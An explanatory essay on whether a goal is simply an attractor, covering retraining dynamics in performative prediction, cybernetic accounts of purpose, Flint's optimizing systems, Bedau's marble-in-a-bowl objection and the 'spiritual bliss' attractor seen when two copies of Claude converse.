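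Some evidence counts against the idea that the program is aiming for a low loss and merely lacks information. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that when the influence is linear, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure it. In the first run of the stocking example, the stock rose by 1 and then by 0.25, so the ratio of the second change to the first is ε = 0.25. Hardt uses this ratio to calculate the stable point directly, but it also gives the optimum, 1/(1 − 2ε) = 2. After two months, the shop's records contain enough information to find the best stock, but retraining still moves to 4/3.

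A shopkeeper with a mistaken belief would have reason to revise it as the stock level fell from 2, because each month's result would be worse than the old data suggested. At 4/3, the actual loss is exactly what last month's data would suggest, so the shopkeeper can't detect the mistake without trying other stock levels. Miller and colleagues propose a procedure that tries a range of models to estimate the distribution map, then chooses the best model for the estimated map. With an accurate estimate, a stocking program using this procedure would choose 2, and the level where it settles would match its objective.

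### Which signals retraining amplifies

Hardt mainly asks what determines where retraining ends up. In his basic model, the average outcome is the sum of a *stable signal*, which does not depend on the prediction model, and ε times that model's prediction. In the stocking example, the stable signal is the base demand of 1. Repeated retraining multiplies it by 1/(1 − ε), giving 4/3 in the long run regardless of the starting stock.

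If a shop sells many products and ε is the same for all of them, their final stocks are proportional to their base demands. If ε differs between products, the order can reverse. A product with a base demand of 2 and an ε of 0.25 ends up with a stock of about 2.67, while one with a base demand of 1 and an ε of 0.75 ends up with 4. Retraining then leads the shop to stock more of the product whose demand responds more to being in stock, even though customers originally wanted the other one more.

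In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90 per cent on how a platform ranks an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality. Retraining in the linear model still converges to a prediction based on quality, but each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap.

Plain retraining diverges when ε is above 1, but Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence. If the penalty adds δθ²/2 to the stocking loss, retraining converges whenever ε is between 0 and 1 + δ. With ε = 2 and δ = 4, the stock goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.28 and 0.312, and settles at 1/3. The penalty makes the process stable, but it also moves the fixed point, which was −1 without the penalty.

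The same analysis covers language models that developers train partly on text from earlier versions. If human-written text, the stable signal, makes up a tenth of each round's data and the latest model generates the rest, the difference between the model's output and human text shrinks by a tenth per round. If all the data come from the model, every model is a fixed point but none is an attractor. These calculations assume unlimited data. Hardt cites other work in which repeated training on generated text made models worse.

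### Stable mixtures of models

The 2020 theorem requires the data to change gradually as the model changes, but real responses can be abrupt. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. When responses jump, a stable model may not exist, as in the traffic example. Even when responses are gradual, finding a stable model can be PPAD-hard if the model strongly influences the data, which makes it about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

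Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems with a *mixture*, which picks one of many stored models at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would do better, on average, on the data the mixture produces. They prove that the models generated by any *no-regret* method form an approximately stable mixture. A no-regret method is one whose average loss comes to match or beat that of the best single model in hindsight. The approximation improves with the number of rounds. The proof requires bounded losses but no assumptions about the distribution map.

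For the traffic forecast, retraining on all past days is a no-regret method. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, ½, 1/3, ½, 2/5 and ½, and they approach ½ over time. The road jams on about half the days, so the best constant forecast for that record is ½, with a loss of ¼. The average loss of the actual forecasts approaches the same value. The stable mixture is also close to optimal here, but Farina and Perdomo note that this isn't true in general.

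As with average play in rock-paper-scissors, the individual models may keep changing, so a stable mixture is only weak evidence of a goal.

### Several retraining parties

Several organisations often retrain at once on data that they all influence. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, give the example of competing banks. If one bank tightens its approval threshold, more applicants turn to the other banks, which changes those banks' data. In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each party's model is the best fit to the data that all the parties' models together produce. In a Nash equilibrium, each party also takes into account how its own model affects the data.

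Suppose two shops each use the stocking program, and each shop's average demand is 1, plus a quarter of its own stock, minus a quarter of its rival's. At the performatively stable equilibrium, each shop stocks 1 and has a loss of −0.5. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either shop could lower its loss to about −0.56 by raising its own stock to 1.5. At the Nash equilibrium, each shop stocks 4/3 and has a loss of −4/9 (about −0.44). The two shops therefore do better when both ignore their influence on demand, although a single shop would do worse.

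Retraining brings the two shops to a joint optimum, because their combined loss is lowest whenever their stocks add up to 2. But the pair does not behave as if the lowest combined loss were its only goal. If someone changes the stocks to 2 and 0, the combined loss is still at its minimum, so a pair with only that goal would have no reason to move. Retraining nevertheless moves the stocks to 1.5 and 0.5, then 1.25 and 0.75, and so on towards 1 each.

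*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a condition for convergence with any number of parties. Its *reflexivity matrix* records, for every pair, how far a change in one party's model can move the other's best model. The *spectral radius* of this matrix is the factor by which each round of such influence multiplies a disturbance in the long run. If it is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable equilibrium from any starting point. For the two stocking shops it is ½, which matches the rate at which their gaps from 1 shrink. The two pricing programs also have a spectral radius of ½, the square root of the product of their slopes.

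This condition depends on who influences whom. An earlier condition, under which Narang and colleagues proved convergence in 2023, combines all the influences into one total, which tends to grow with the number of parties. Suppose nine parties form a ring, and a change in one party's model shifts only the next party's best model, by half as much. The total is 1.5, too high for the earlier guarantee, but the spectral radius is only 0.5.

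Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems above the threshold in which losses mount steadily for a time under any learning method, provided that each party has only local information. This is a worst case, and a system above the threshold can still settle if some of the influences cancel out. Farina and Perdomo's result on mixtures also extends to several parties. If each party uses a no-regret method, their joint record is approximately stable for all of them, regardless of their number or how strongly they affect each other.

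Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, simulated several retraining parties using real starting data. In one test, 28 countries that accounted for 99 per cent of crude oil exports in 2021 adjusted how much they sold. In the other, Uber and Lyft adjusted their prices in 11 parts of Boston. They compared plain retraining with a version that estimates how strongly the parties' decisions affect the data and adds a penalty large enough to ensure convergence. The table gives the parties' combined revenue, averaged over ten runs, for the weakest and strongest market responses tried.

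| Test | Market response | Plain retraining | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil exports | weakest | $85 billion | $618 billion |
| Oil exports | strongest | $64 billion | $448 billion |
| Uber and Lyft | weakest | $207,515 | $228,348 |
| Uber and Lyft | strongest | $49,624 | $214,854 |

With the penalty, both groups settled within ten rounds. In the oil test, plain retraining had trouble reaching an equilibrium, so its low revenue there is little evidence of how good a stable equilibrium would be. The penalty also changes each party's loss, so the state the parties reach is stable for the penalised losses but may not be stable for the original ones. In both tests the researchers chose the formula for the market's response, so the results do not show how real oil buyers or passengers would react.

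## The case for treating a goal as an attractor

Whether the stocking program had a goal seemed to depend on which objective its code contained. On an older view, the code doesn't matter, because a goal is a kind of attractor, a state that a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. *What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023) states this view: "The end state itself is the goal."

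The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Observers recognise goal-directed behaviour by three signs. *Equifinality* is reaching the same end state from different starts or by different paths. *Plasticity* is reaching an end by varied routes. *Persistence* is correcting course when something threatens to prevent that end.
2. An attractor with a wide basin produces all three signs.
3. Nothing else that an observer could detect separates pursuing a state from being attracted to it.
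4. So a goal is an attractor.

If the argument works, it immediately answers the question about groups. The two pricing programs return to (4, 4) from any starting prices, so (4, 4) would be their goal.

### Where the three signs come from

In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the cells of a two-cell sea urchin embryo by shaking it. Each cell grew into a complete but smaller larva. Driesch came to believe that no physical mechanism could reach the same form from such different starting points, and he attributed the result to a non-material agency he called entelechy.

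The Austrian biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who made equifinality a central idea of his general theory of systems, thought that physics could explain it. Living things are *open systems*, which take in matter and give it off. Suppose that each minute a tank gains 1 gram of salt and loses a tenth of what it holds. It ends up with 10 grams whether it starts with none or with 50, because the gain and the loss balance only at 10. A sealed tank keeps whatever amount it started with. But some closed systems do have equifinality. For example, a sealed substance that changes back and forth between two forms can reach the same proportions from any starting mixture. UIA's *Equifinality*, an encyclopedia entry, therefore goes too far when it says that closed systems cannot have equifinality.

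During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, says this work led to an essay that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In that essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not what it is made of. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement leads to no final condition.

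They explained such behaviour by *negative feedback*, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the next movement so that it reduces the error. This removes the old worry that a goal would have to act backwards in time, because the torpedo responds only to its present error.

Philosophers then tried to describe the pattern without relying on one mechanism. In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff compared what a system does with what it would have done in other circumstances. In his sense, a gunner tracking an aircraft aims at it if the gun would have turned left had the aircraft done so. R. B. Braithwaite emphasised the range of circumstances in which a system still reaches its end. Ernest Nagel used both plasticity and persistence. According to Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Nagel's definition of plasticity covers different starting positions as well as different paths, so it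 includes equifinality.

Bedau illustrates the approach with the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. After a drink, the kidneys remove more water. After heavy sweating, the muscles release more water into the blood. The starting concentration and the organ that mainly corrects it both vary, but the blood returns to the same level.

### From feedback to attractors

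Feedback is easy to trace in a torpedo, which has one error to correct, but much harder to trace in a group whose members all affect one another. Drack and Pouvreau (2015) recount in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"* that the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby argued such a system has to be studied as a whole, not as a collection of separate feedback loops. Dynamical systems theory makes this possible because it requires only the system's state and the rule that changes it.

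Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, uses the attractor to explain all three signs, as well as negative feedback and the concerted action of a system's parts. Every state in a basin leads to the attractor, which gives equifinality. Different starting states follow different paths, which gives plasticity. The system returns to the attractor after any displacement that stays inside the basin, because the displacement only gives it a new starting state, and this is persistence. In the two-shop example, prices of 9 and 4 return to (4, 4) by a different path from prices of 10 and 0, and each program's adjustment makes sense only alongside the other's.

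Heylighen adds that the attractor must lie far from equilibrium, so that the system needs a supply of energy to stay there. He needs a condition like this because a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl shows the same three signs.

The second premise therefore follows from the definitions. The argument depends mostly on the third. In its favour, the obvious candidates for a missing ingredient are hard to observe or unnecessary. Nobody can see a conscious intention, and a homing torpedo does not need one. The premise also doesn't imply that every movement is the pursuit of a goal. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (2021) contrasts a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat, which can keep heading for the same harbour when the wind changes, even if it has to zigzag against the wind.

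But the two stocking programs with different losses are a problem for the premise, because they behave identically under ordinary retraining. If someone gave both programs an accurate estimate of how stock affects demand, the program with the original loss would move to 2, while the squared-gap program would stay at 4/3. The difference in their aims is therefore observable, but only after the dynamics change. A defender of the premise has to count such changes among the observations, and then finding an attractor by displacement alone is not enough to identify a goal.

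### Flint's optimizing systems

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint gave a widely read version of the idea in *The ground of optimization*. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards one of a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction around them. The system must also keep this tendency, with the same targets, when something perturbs it along the way.

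His first example is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It stores an estimate *x*, scores it by (*x*² − 2)², and repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

An estimate of 1 becomes 1.004 and climbs towards 1.414. Close to the answer, each step removes 1.6 per cent of the remaining gap. If someone overwrites the estimate with 5 while the program is running, the next step gives 4.54 and the estimate keeps falling until it reaches 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such interference.

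The basin is smaller than Flint suggests. He writes that the first guess can be any number, but a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, whose square is also 2. A guess of 20 overshoots to about −11.8 and also ends at −1.414. For guesses above about 22.4, the steps grow without limit.

His second example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder removes a few walls at night, the builders replace them the next day, and the chamber still ends up containing the house in the blueprint. It will not reach that state if the intruder destroys the materials or kills the builders.

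The definition also excludes rolling billiard balls, because although they come to rest, moving one mid-roll changes where they all stop. It excludes water in a capped bottle because the water starts inside as well as staying there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

Flint compares optimizing systems on three measures. The last column of the table applies them to the pricing programs.

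| Measure | Robot moving a vase | Tree | Two pricing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robustness**: how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb, and how large | Recovers if someone moves the vase, but small faults in the robot can stop it | Regrows after losing leaves, branches or even its trunk | Recover from any change to the prices, but not from most edits to the rules |
| **Duality**: how clearly it divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes | Clearly, into robot and vase | Not at all | Partly: the programs move the prices, but neither program does so alone |
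| **Retargetability**: whether a tiny change would give it a new target | Yes, a change to the robot's memory | Only by editing the genes in all its cells at once | Yes, changing a 2 to a 3 in one rule |

Flint suggests that retargetability, the possibility of changing a system's target, may point towards something like the concept of an agent. But almost any rule with an adjustable constant is retargetable, as the pricing programs show.

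A reviewer of the essay objected that the clause about perturbations is redundant because, by definition, a system moved to another point in its basin returns. This is right for displacements, so the clause adds something only if perturbations include changes to the rules or surroundings, as they sometimes do in Flint's examples. The reviewer also argued that agents can learn, and so can steer towards an outcome without knowing beforehand what kind of world they are in, but the definition does not require this ability.

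### No agent needed inside

Many accounts of goals begin with an agent and ask what it wants. This approach is hard to apply to a group, because there may be no member or committee that wants what the group brings about. Flint considers the whole system instead. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from severe damage, yet it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Even its DNA does nothing without the cells that read it and the leaves and roots that supply those cells. Flint compares looking for the responsible part to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

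The definition therefore applies to groups without adjustment. The two pricing programs form an optimizing system, and so do the three shops that circle through their advertising times. An observer does not have to find a leader, a shared plan or any communication beyond the members' effects on each other.

Flint, however, distinguishes optimizing systems from goal-directed agents. He classes a tree as only the first, and reserves the second label for things like a robot whose goal is to move a ball. His definition shows only that the lack of a central agent does not rule out a collective goal. Concluding that a system has such a goal also requires accepting Heylighen's identification of goals with attractors.

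### Cycles, sets and goals never reached

Rosenblueth and colleagues denied purpose to a clock because it has no final condition, but this standard seems too strict, since it would keep any cycle from being a goal. A night watchman who walks the same round until morning has a goal, and if a locked door forces him off his route, he rejoins it further on. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* counts a stable pattern in time as a goal, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* counts a set of states, such as every body temperature between about 35 and 40 degrees. The attractor view can include both, since an attractor may be a loop or a region.

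The loop must attract, however. Flint gives a satellite's orbit as an example of a limit cycle, but elsewhere he rightly denies that a satellite is an optimizing system, because a nudge permanently changes its orbit. The loops in rock-paper-scissors fail for the same reason. The six-step advertising loop does attract, and one can describe its target as never having all three shops advertise at once. A set must also be small compared with its basin, or the claim that a system seeks it is empty.

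Goals that a system never quite reaches pose little difficulty for treating a goal as an attractor. Bedau notes that the traditional account requires only that a system swing around its goal or get ever closer to it. The two shops' prices meet this condition because they keep getting closer to 4 without ever reaching it.

Outright failure is harder to explain if a goal is an attractor. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient is plainly trying to drink, although the hand's movement has no attractor at the mouth. A defender can reply that the relevant system is the whole person, who may put the glass down and ask for a straw. This reply does not help with an example the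 philosopher Israel Scheffler gave in 1959, in which a cat crouches at a mouse hole with no mouse inside. The cat cannot reach a mouse, so to say that it is after one, the defender has to describe where it would end up in other surroundings. The goal is then an attractor of a different system from the one being observed.

Some goals have no end point, as in Flint's example of a person working to make money with no upper limit. Principia Cybernetica Web handles such cases by allowing a goal to be a rate of increase. But then the two Amazon booksellers' programs also had a goal, because if someone had halved one seller's price for the book about flies, the prices would have resumed climbing at the same rate. Anyone who treats a goal as an attractor must therefore either deny that making ever more money is a goal or accept that the programs were jointly pursuing an ever higher price for the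 book.

### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Language models provide a real test of equifinality. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, or testing report, for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its researchers had connected two copies of Opus 4 and given them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space standing for silence. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor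 and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

The open-ended prompts are all similar, so they test only a narrow range of starting points. Anthropic's automated safety tests are more informative because they gave the model specific tasks or roles, some harmful. About 13 per cent of those interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended in lines reminiscent of Zen. The basin of attraction therefore extends well beyond friendly chat, although most of the interactions did not reach that state within 50 turns.

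In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) later tested seven models, running five 60-message conversations between two copies of each. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the bliss state in the first half and stayed there. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. The state is therefore not limited to one company's models. But every conversation used the same framing prompt and opened with "Hello!", so the experiment is stronger evidence that different models can reach the same state than that one model reaches it from different starting points.

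Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, varied the starting points more. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and subtracted the average for its topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies drifted towards its own style on every topic. Their plots and repeated runs support this better than their separation score does. They take a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, and all eight models scored above 1. But two models whose endings had exactly the same distribution would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that.

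Where a conversation settles depends on which models are paired. In conversations between different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended on average 27 per cent of the way from its usual ending towards its partner's, and GPT-4.1 nano ended 67 per cent of the way.

The attractor also depends on training. Anthropic repeated the open-ended experiment in 2026 with newer models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of the results, reports that the most common topic was performativity for Claude Opus 4.6 and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty. According to *Section 7* of the summary, 55 per cent of its conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation, without the bliss or the strings of emoji.

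One explanation of the original state does not involve a goal. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander compares the state to a game in which an AI model repeatedly copies an image and usually ends with the same kind of caricature. Ko and Geiping summarise the idea as the amplification of small biases, with each copy of Claude returning a slightly stronger version of its partner's tendencies. They also cite work in which a language model repeatedly paraphrased a text and ended up alternating between two versions, a limit cycle that few people would call a goal.

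A toy rule shows how far amplification can go. Suppose spiritual language makes up a share *x* of each message, and each reply raises that share by 0.2 × *x* × (1 − *x*). A conversation that starts at 1 per cent reaches 3.5 per cent after seven replies and about 75 per cent after thirty. Any starting share above zero rises towards 100 per cent, at varying speeds, and if someone pushes the share back down to 5 per cent, it climbs again. Although each reply only exaggerates the message before it, the rule produces equifinality and persistence, and with more than one kind of spiritual language it could also produce varied routes.

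A supporter of the attractor view can answer that this is what having a goal amounts to, and that the toy pair has one. More conversations with the same ending would not resolve the disagreement, because both sides already expect them. Another of Anthropic's observations is more relevant. When the researchers let the copies of Claude end the conversation, the copies stopped after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other but not reached the bliss state. If they had been seeking that state, they would probably have kept talking until they reached it.

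## The marble-in-a-bowl objection and the answers to it

If a goal is just an attractor, then a marble in a bowl has the goal of reaching the bottom, because it rolls there from any side and rolls back after a push. A pendulum with friction likewise returns to rest after a gust of wind. Yet hardly anyone would say that a marble or a pendulum is pursuing something. Bedau's *equilibrium problem* is how to exclude such cases while keeping real ones, such as a woodpecker hunting for grubs. Even Ernest Nagel, who defended defining goal-directedness by plasticity and persistence, admitted that the definition fits "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

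The two pricing programs that return to (4, 4) might be no different from the marble. If some further feature distinguishes the woodpecker from the marble, one can check whether the programs have it.

### Six conditions on how a system works

Nagel thought marbles and pendulums were too simple to have goals, so he looked for an extra condition on how a system works. Bedau considers six versions of this condition and argues that each either includes a system without a goal or excludes a system with one.

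The first requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, so that the value of one at a given moment does not determine the value of the other. This excludes an ideal pendulum, which only gravity governs. But a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band meets this requirement if the band's length changes with the air temperature, because temperature and gravity vary independently. So does a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, because gravity on the bob varies with the balloon's height, which depends on air pressure. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal, and most real pendulums already meet the requirement because air resistance and other influences also vary.

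In both these pendulums, only gravity pulls the bob back. The second condition therefore requires at least two independent *restoring* forces. The system that controls water in a mammal's blood passes, because the kidneys and the muscles both help restore the level. Unfortunately, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also passes.

However, gravity and the magnet do not work together, so the third condition requires the restoring forces to be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the mammal, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water in the blood and not to each other.

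The fourth condition requires the forces that deflect the system to be independent of those that restore it. A pendulum fails this condition because gravity pulls the bob back harder the further a gust pushes it. But an animal's kidneys also remove more water the more the animal drinks. Any persistent system has to match its correction to the disturbance, so this condition excludes most systems that do have goals.

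Nagel then made an exception for a match that the system itself produces. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the match depends on how the parts are connected and not on a law of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble, because if someone shatters the bowl, pushing the marble no longer produces a force that returns it.

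The sixth condition, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires the causal link between disturbance and correction to be complicated or indirect. Bedau's counterexample is a machine in which a steel bob hangs on a rubber band over an electromagnet in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of the rubber band. The machine is complicated, but it has no more of a goal than a plain pendulum.

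This last counterexample is weaker than the others. The waterfall and the traffic affect how strongly the magnet pulls, but moving the bob still changes the pull on it directly. A defender could require one part of the system to detect the disturbance and another to act on it, as in a thermostat.

Bedau does not discuss software, but one can apply the same conditions to the two pricing programs. The pair meets the first three because the two prices can take any combination of values, each program helps to restore them, and each responds to the other. It meets the fifth because the prices return only while the programs are running. It meets the sixth because each program reads one price and sets another, and a change in A's price comes back to A only through B. The pair fails only the fourth condition, which the mammal fails too. By these standards it resembles an animal more than a marble,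 and it does better on coordination than the kidneys and muscles. But if Bedau is right that a system can meet such conditions without having a goal, meeting them does little to show that the pair has one.

### Energy that holds a state in place

Heylighen's requirement that a goal lie far from energetic equilibrium excludes the marble in a different way. A marble at the bottom of the bowl stays there without using energy because it has no lower place to go, whereas a mammal in a cold room has to burn food to stay warm. Principia Cybernetica Web expresses the difference in terms of work: a merely stable system returns by itself, but a goal-directed one must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. This suggests testing a system by cutting off its energy and seeing whether the state lasts.

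A candle flame, like a mammal, lasts only while it has fuel and air, and it recovers its shape after a draught. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that a tendency to return to an attractor is not enough for agency. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the standards for what each should maintain have different origins. A person chooses a thermostat's temperature, whereas a cell has to maintain the organisation that keeps it alive.

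Other accounts add requirements to the energy condition for similar reasons. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe linked self-organising processes. Each process tends to undermine itself, but it also restrains that tendency in the other and produces the conditions the other needs. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) requires a system to gather reliable information about its surroundings and use it to keep itself viable. A lone flame seems to meet neither requirement. The pricing programs don't meet them either, since they would go on existing whatever the prices were.

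The energy condition may also exclude too much. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied Lenia, a grid simulation in which every cell holds a number between 0 and 1. At each step, a cell's number rises or falls depending on a weighted average of the cells around it. Under some rules, a patch of active cells keeps its shape while gliding across the grid. Researchers call these patches creatures, and each is an attractor because its shape returns after many kinds of disturbance.

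The team blocked parts of the grid so that each cell's average used only the unblocked cells nearby. They put four creatures in ten arrangements of blocked areas, started each in 360 directions and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. Three of the creatures tended to turn away from the blocked areas or travel along their edges, although nobody had designed the rules to produce this. The fourth usually died when it touched one.

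To find out why, the team blocked a small square at each point on a creature's body. The creature turned away from the blocked side. It made large turns only when its shape became badly distorted during recovery, so the disturbances that turned it most also came close to destroying it. Creatures that recovered regained the same shape whatever the disturbance, but often had a new heading, which varied with the disturbance. Cool and colleagues call this *partial equifinality*.

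Lenia has no quantity that clearly corresponds to energy, so Heylighen's condition excludes its creatures however varied their behaviour is. Cool and colleagues suggest instead placing every system, including the marble, on a single scale based on the structure of its attractor, judged partly by how many ways the system can change while staying within the attractor.

Heylighen could reply that the creatures only look goal-directed. The experiment cannot refute this, because it measured their behaviour and both sides accept the measurements. Marbles also show partial equifinality. After a push, a marble in a long, level gutter returns to the bottom but may stop at a different place along the gutter.

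The energy condition gives no clear verdict on the pricing programs. The servers use electricity, but the electricity does not hold the prices at 4. If both programs lost power, the posted prices would stay where they were, whether at 4 or at 9. A marble returns to its resting place without power, and a mammal without food drifts away from its usual temperature, but the prices would do neither. The pair comes slightly closer than the marble to meeting Principia Cybernetica Web's version of the condition, since the programs must act to bring the prices back. But if the programs did nothing, (4, 4) would still be a resting state, as would every other pair of prices. Keeping a body at its usual temperature takes energy because heat leaks away, and nothing comparable happens to a price.

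### An outcome that is good for something

Bedau concludes that the marble's return to the bottom does no good to anyone or anything, and that no change to its mechanics could supply this missing benefit. He supports this by adding a beneficiary, such as an animal whose sense of balance depends on a marble-like body inside a bowl-shaped organ, or a person who uses a marble and bowl to test whether a table is steady. The marble moves exactly as before, but it now belongs to a system with a goal.

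One could object that the animal or person adds complexity as well as value. Bedau answers that a solar system is also complex, yet a simple equilibrium system inside it need not have a goal.

He also holds that something can be good for a thing only if the thing has interests of its own, independent of what anyone else wants from it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the vortex in a draining bathtub, even though the vortex cannot last without it. The value condition therefore excludes the flames and hurricanes that pass the energy test.

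But people also pursue things that benefit nobody, such as a worthless cure. Bedau concedes in a note that it can be enough that someone believed the outcome was valuable or intended it to be. However, an intention is already directed at a goal, so in these cases the account explains one goal by another. For plants, the account relies on interests that involve no intention, and Bedau offers no full theory of what gives a thing such interests. The value condition is also hard to use as a test. The marble rolls the same way whether or not doing so helps anyone, so no experiment on the marble and bowl alone could show whether the condition is met.

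For the pricing programs, we can at least calculate who gains when prices return to (4, 4). At (3, 3) each shop earns 12 a day, and the return raises that to 16. At (5, 5) each earns 20, and the return lowers that to 16. Customers lose when prices rise from 3 and gain when they fall from 5, so neither group benefits in both cases.

Each program may still serve its own shop, much as the marble and bowl serve the person testing the table, so Bedau's account allows each shop to have a goal. A collective goal would need more, because two rival shops, as a pair, do not seem to have interests the way a plant does. If a regulator ran both programs to keep prices near 4, the prices would move in the same way, but their return would serve the regulator's purpose. On this account, an observer would have to know who was using the programs, and why, before calling (4, 4) a goal.

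### Accepting that the marble optimizes

One can also accept the conclusion that Bedau finds absurd, as Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, does in *Defining optimization*. Dovetail observes that most attempts to define optimization, including *The ground of optimization*, count any system heading for an attractor as an optimizer. It accepts this and treats agents as a smaller and more interesting class of optimizers. Dovetail says that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are "trying" to bring about a change.

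Nagel saw that accepting every such case creates a problem, because a word is of little use for drawing distinctions if it applies to almost everything. Dovetail can reply that the word "agent" can be used to make the distinction instead. But that only moves the equilibrium problem to the definition of "agent", since one still has to find out what trying to reach a state involves beyond what a marble does when it rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

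Bedau raises a further difficulty about faulty systems. Suppose a thermostat's owner sets it to 20 degrees, but a broken sensor makes it hold the room at 30. If its goal is whatever state it restores, then it is succeeding at holding 30 rather than failing to hold 20. Similarly, if shop A's owner meant to type 3 into the pricing rule but typed 2, then (4, 4) would still be the pair's target on this view, even though it results from a typing error.

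The ability to take a detour might distinguish the smaller class. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* starts with a system that only moves downhill on a landscape and builds up to one that can move away from its destination for a while to get closer later. A slow marble on the wrong side of a ridge stays there, but a dog that cannot get through a fence may run round it.

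The pricing programs never take such a detour. Whatever the starting prices, the larger of the two prices' gaps from 4 shrinks by half every day, so the pair never moves further from (4, 4) to reach it. By this standard the pair is an optimizer, like the marble, but not an agent.

### Goals that depend on an observer

Bedau also considers the idea that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. He raises three objections. The idea implies that there would be no goals without humans, and that undiscovered species have none. And a person may care whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

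These objections have less force under Dennett's test, which asks whether it is *useful* to describe a system as having a goal. Such a description could be useful even if nobody had yet thought of it, so an undiscovered animal could have goals. Marvin Minsky defends a similar view in *7.9 INTENTIONS*, a section of *The Society of Mind*. He argues that it is futile to ask whether a machine "really" wants something, because the notion of a goal is a tool for giving simple descriptions. But his own example is a rolling ball, whose motion one can predict perfectly by supposing that it aims to reduce its energy, so a test based on predictive usefulness does not rule out the marble having a goal.

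Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, suggests that the things people call goal-directed may have little in common except the reaction they provoke. The usual examples include a tadpole becoming a frog, a salmon finding its home stream and a person writing an article. We learn nothing about how one of these works from knowing how another does. He also cites psychological evidence that from an early age people tend to see purpose where there is none. For instance, experiments have shown that hunting *Portia* spiders choose each direction by a simple rule based on horizontal lines in their field of view, although they go round obstacles so skilfully that they seem to plan their routes. The spiders' behaviour is also a reason not to rely on detours as a sign of agency.

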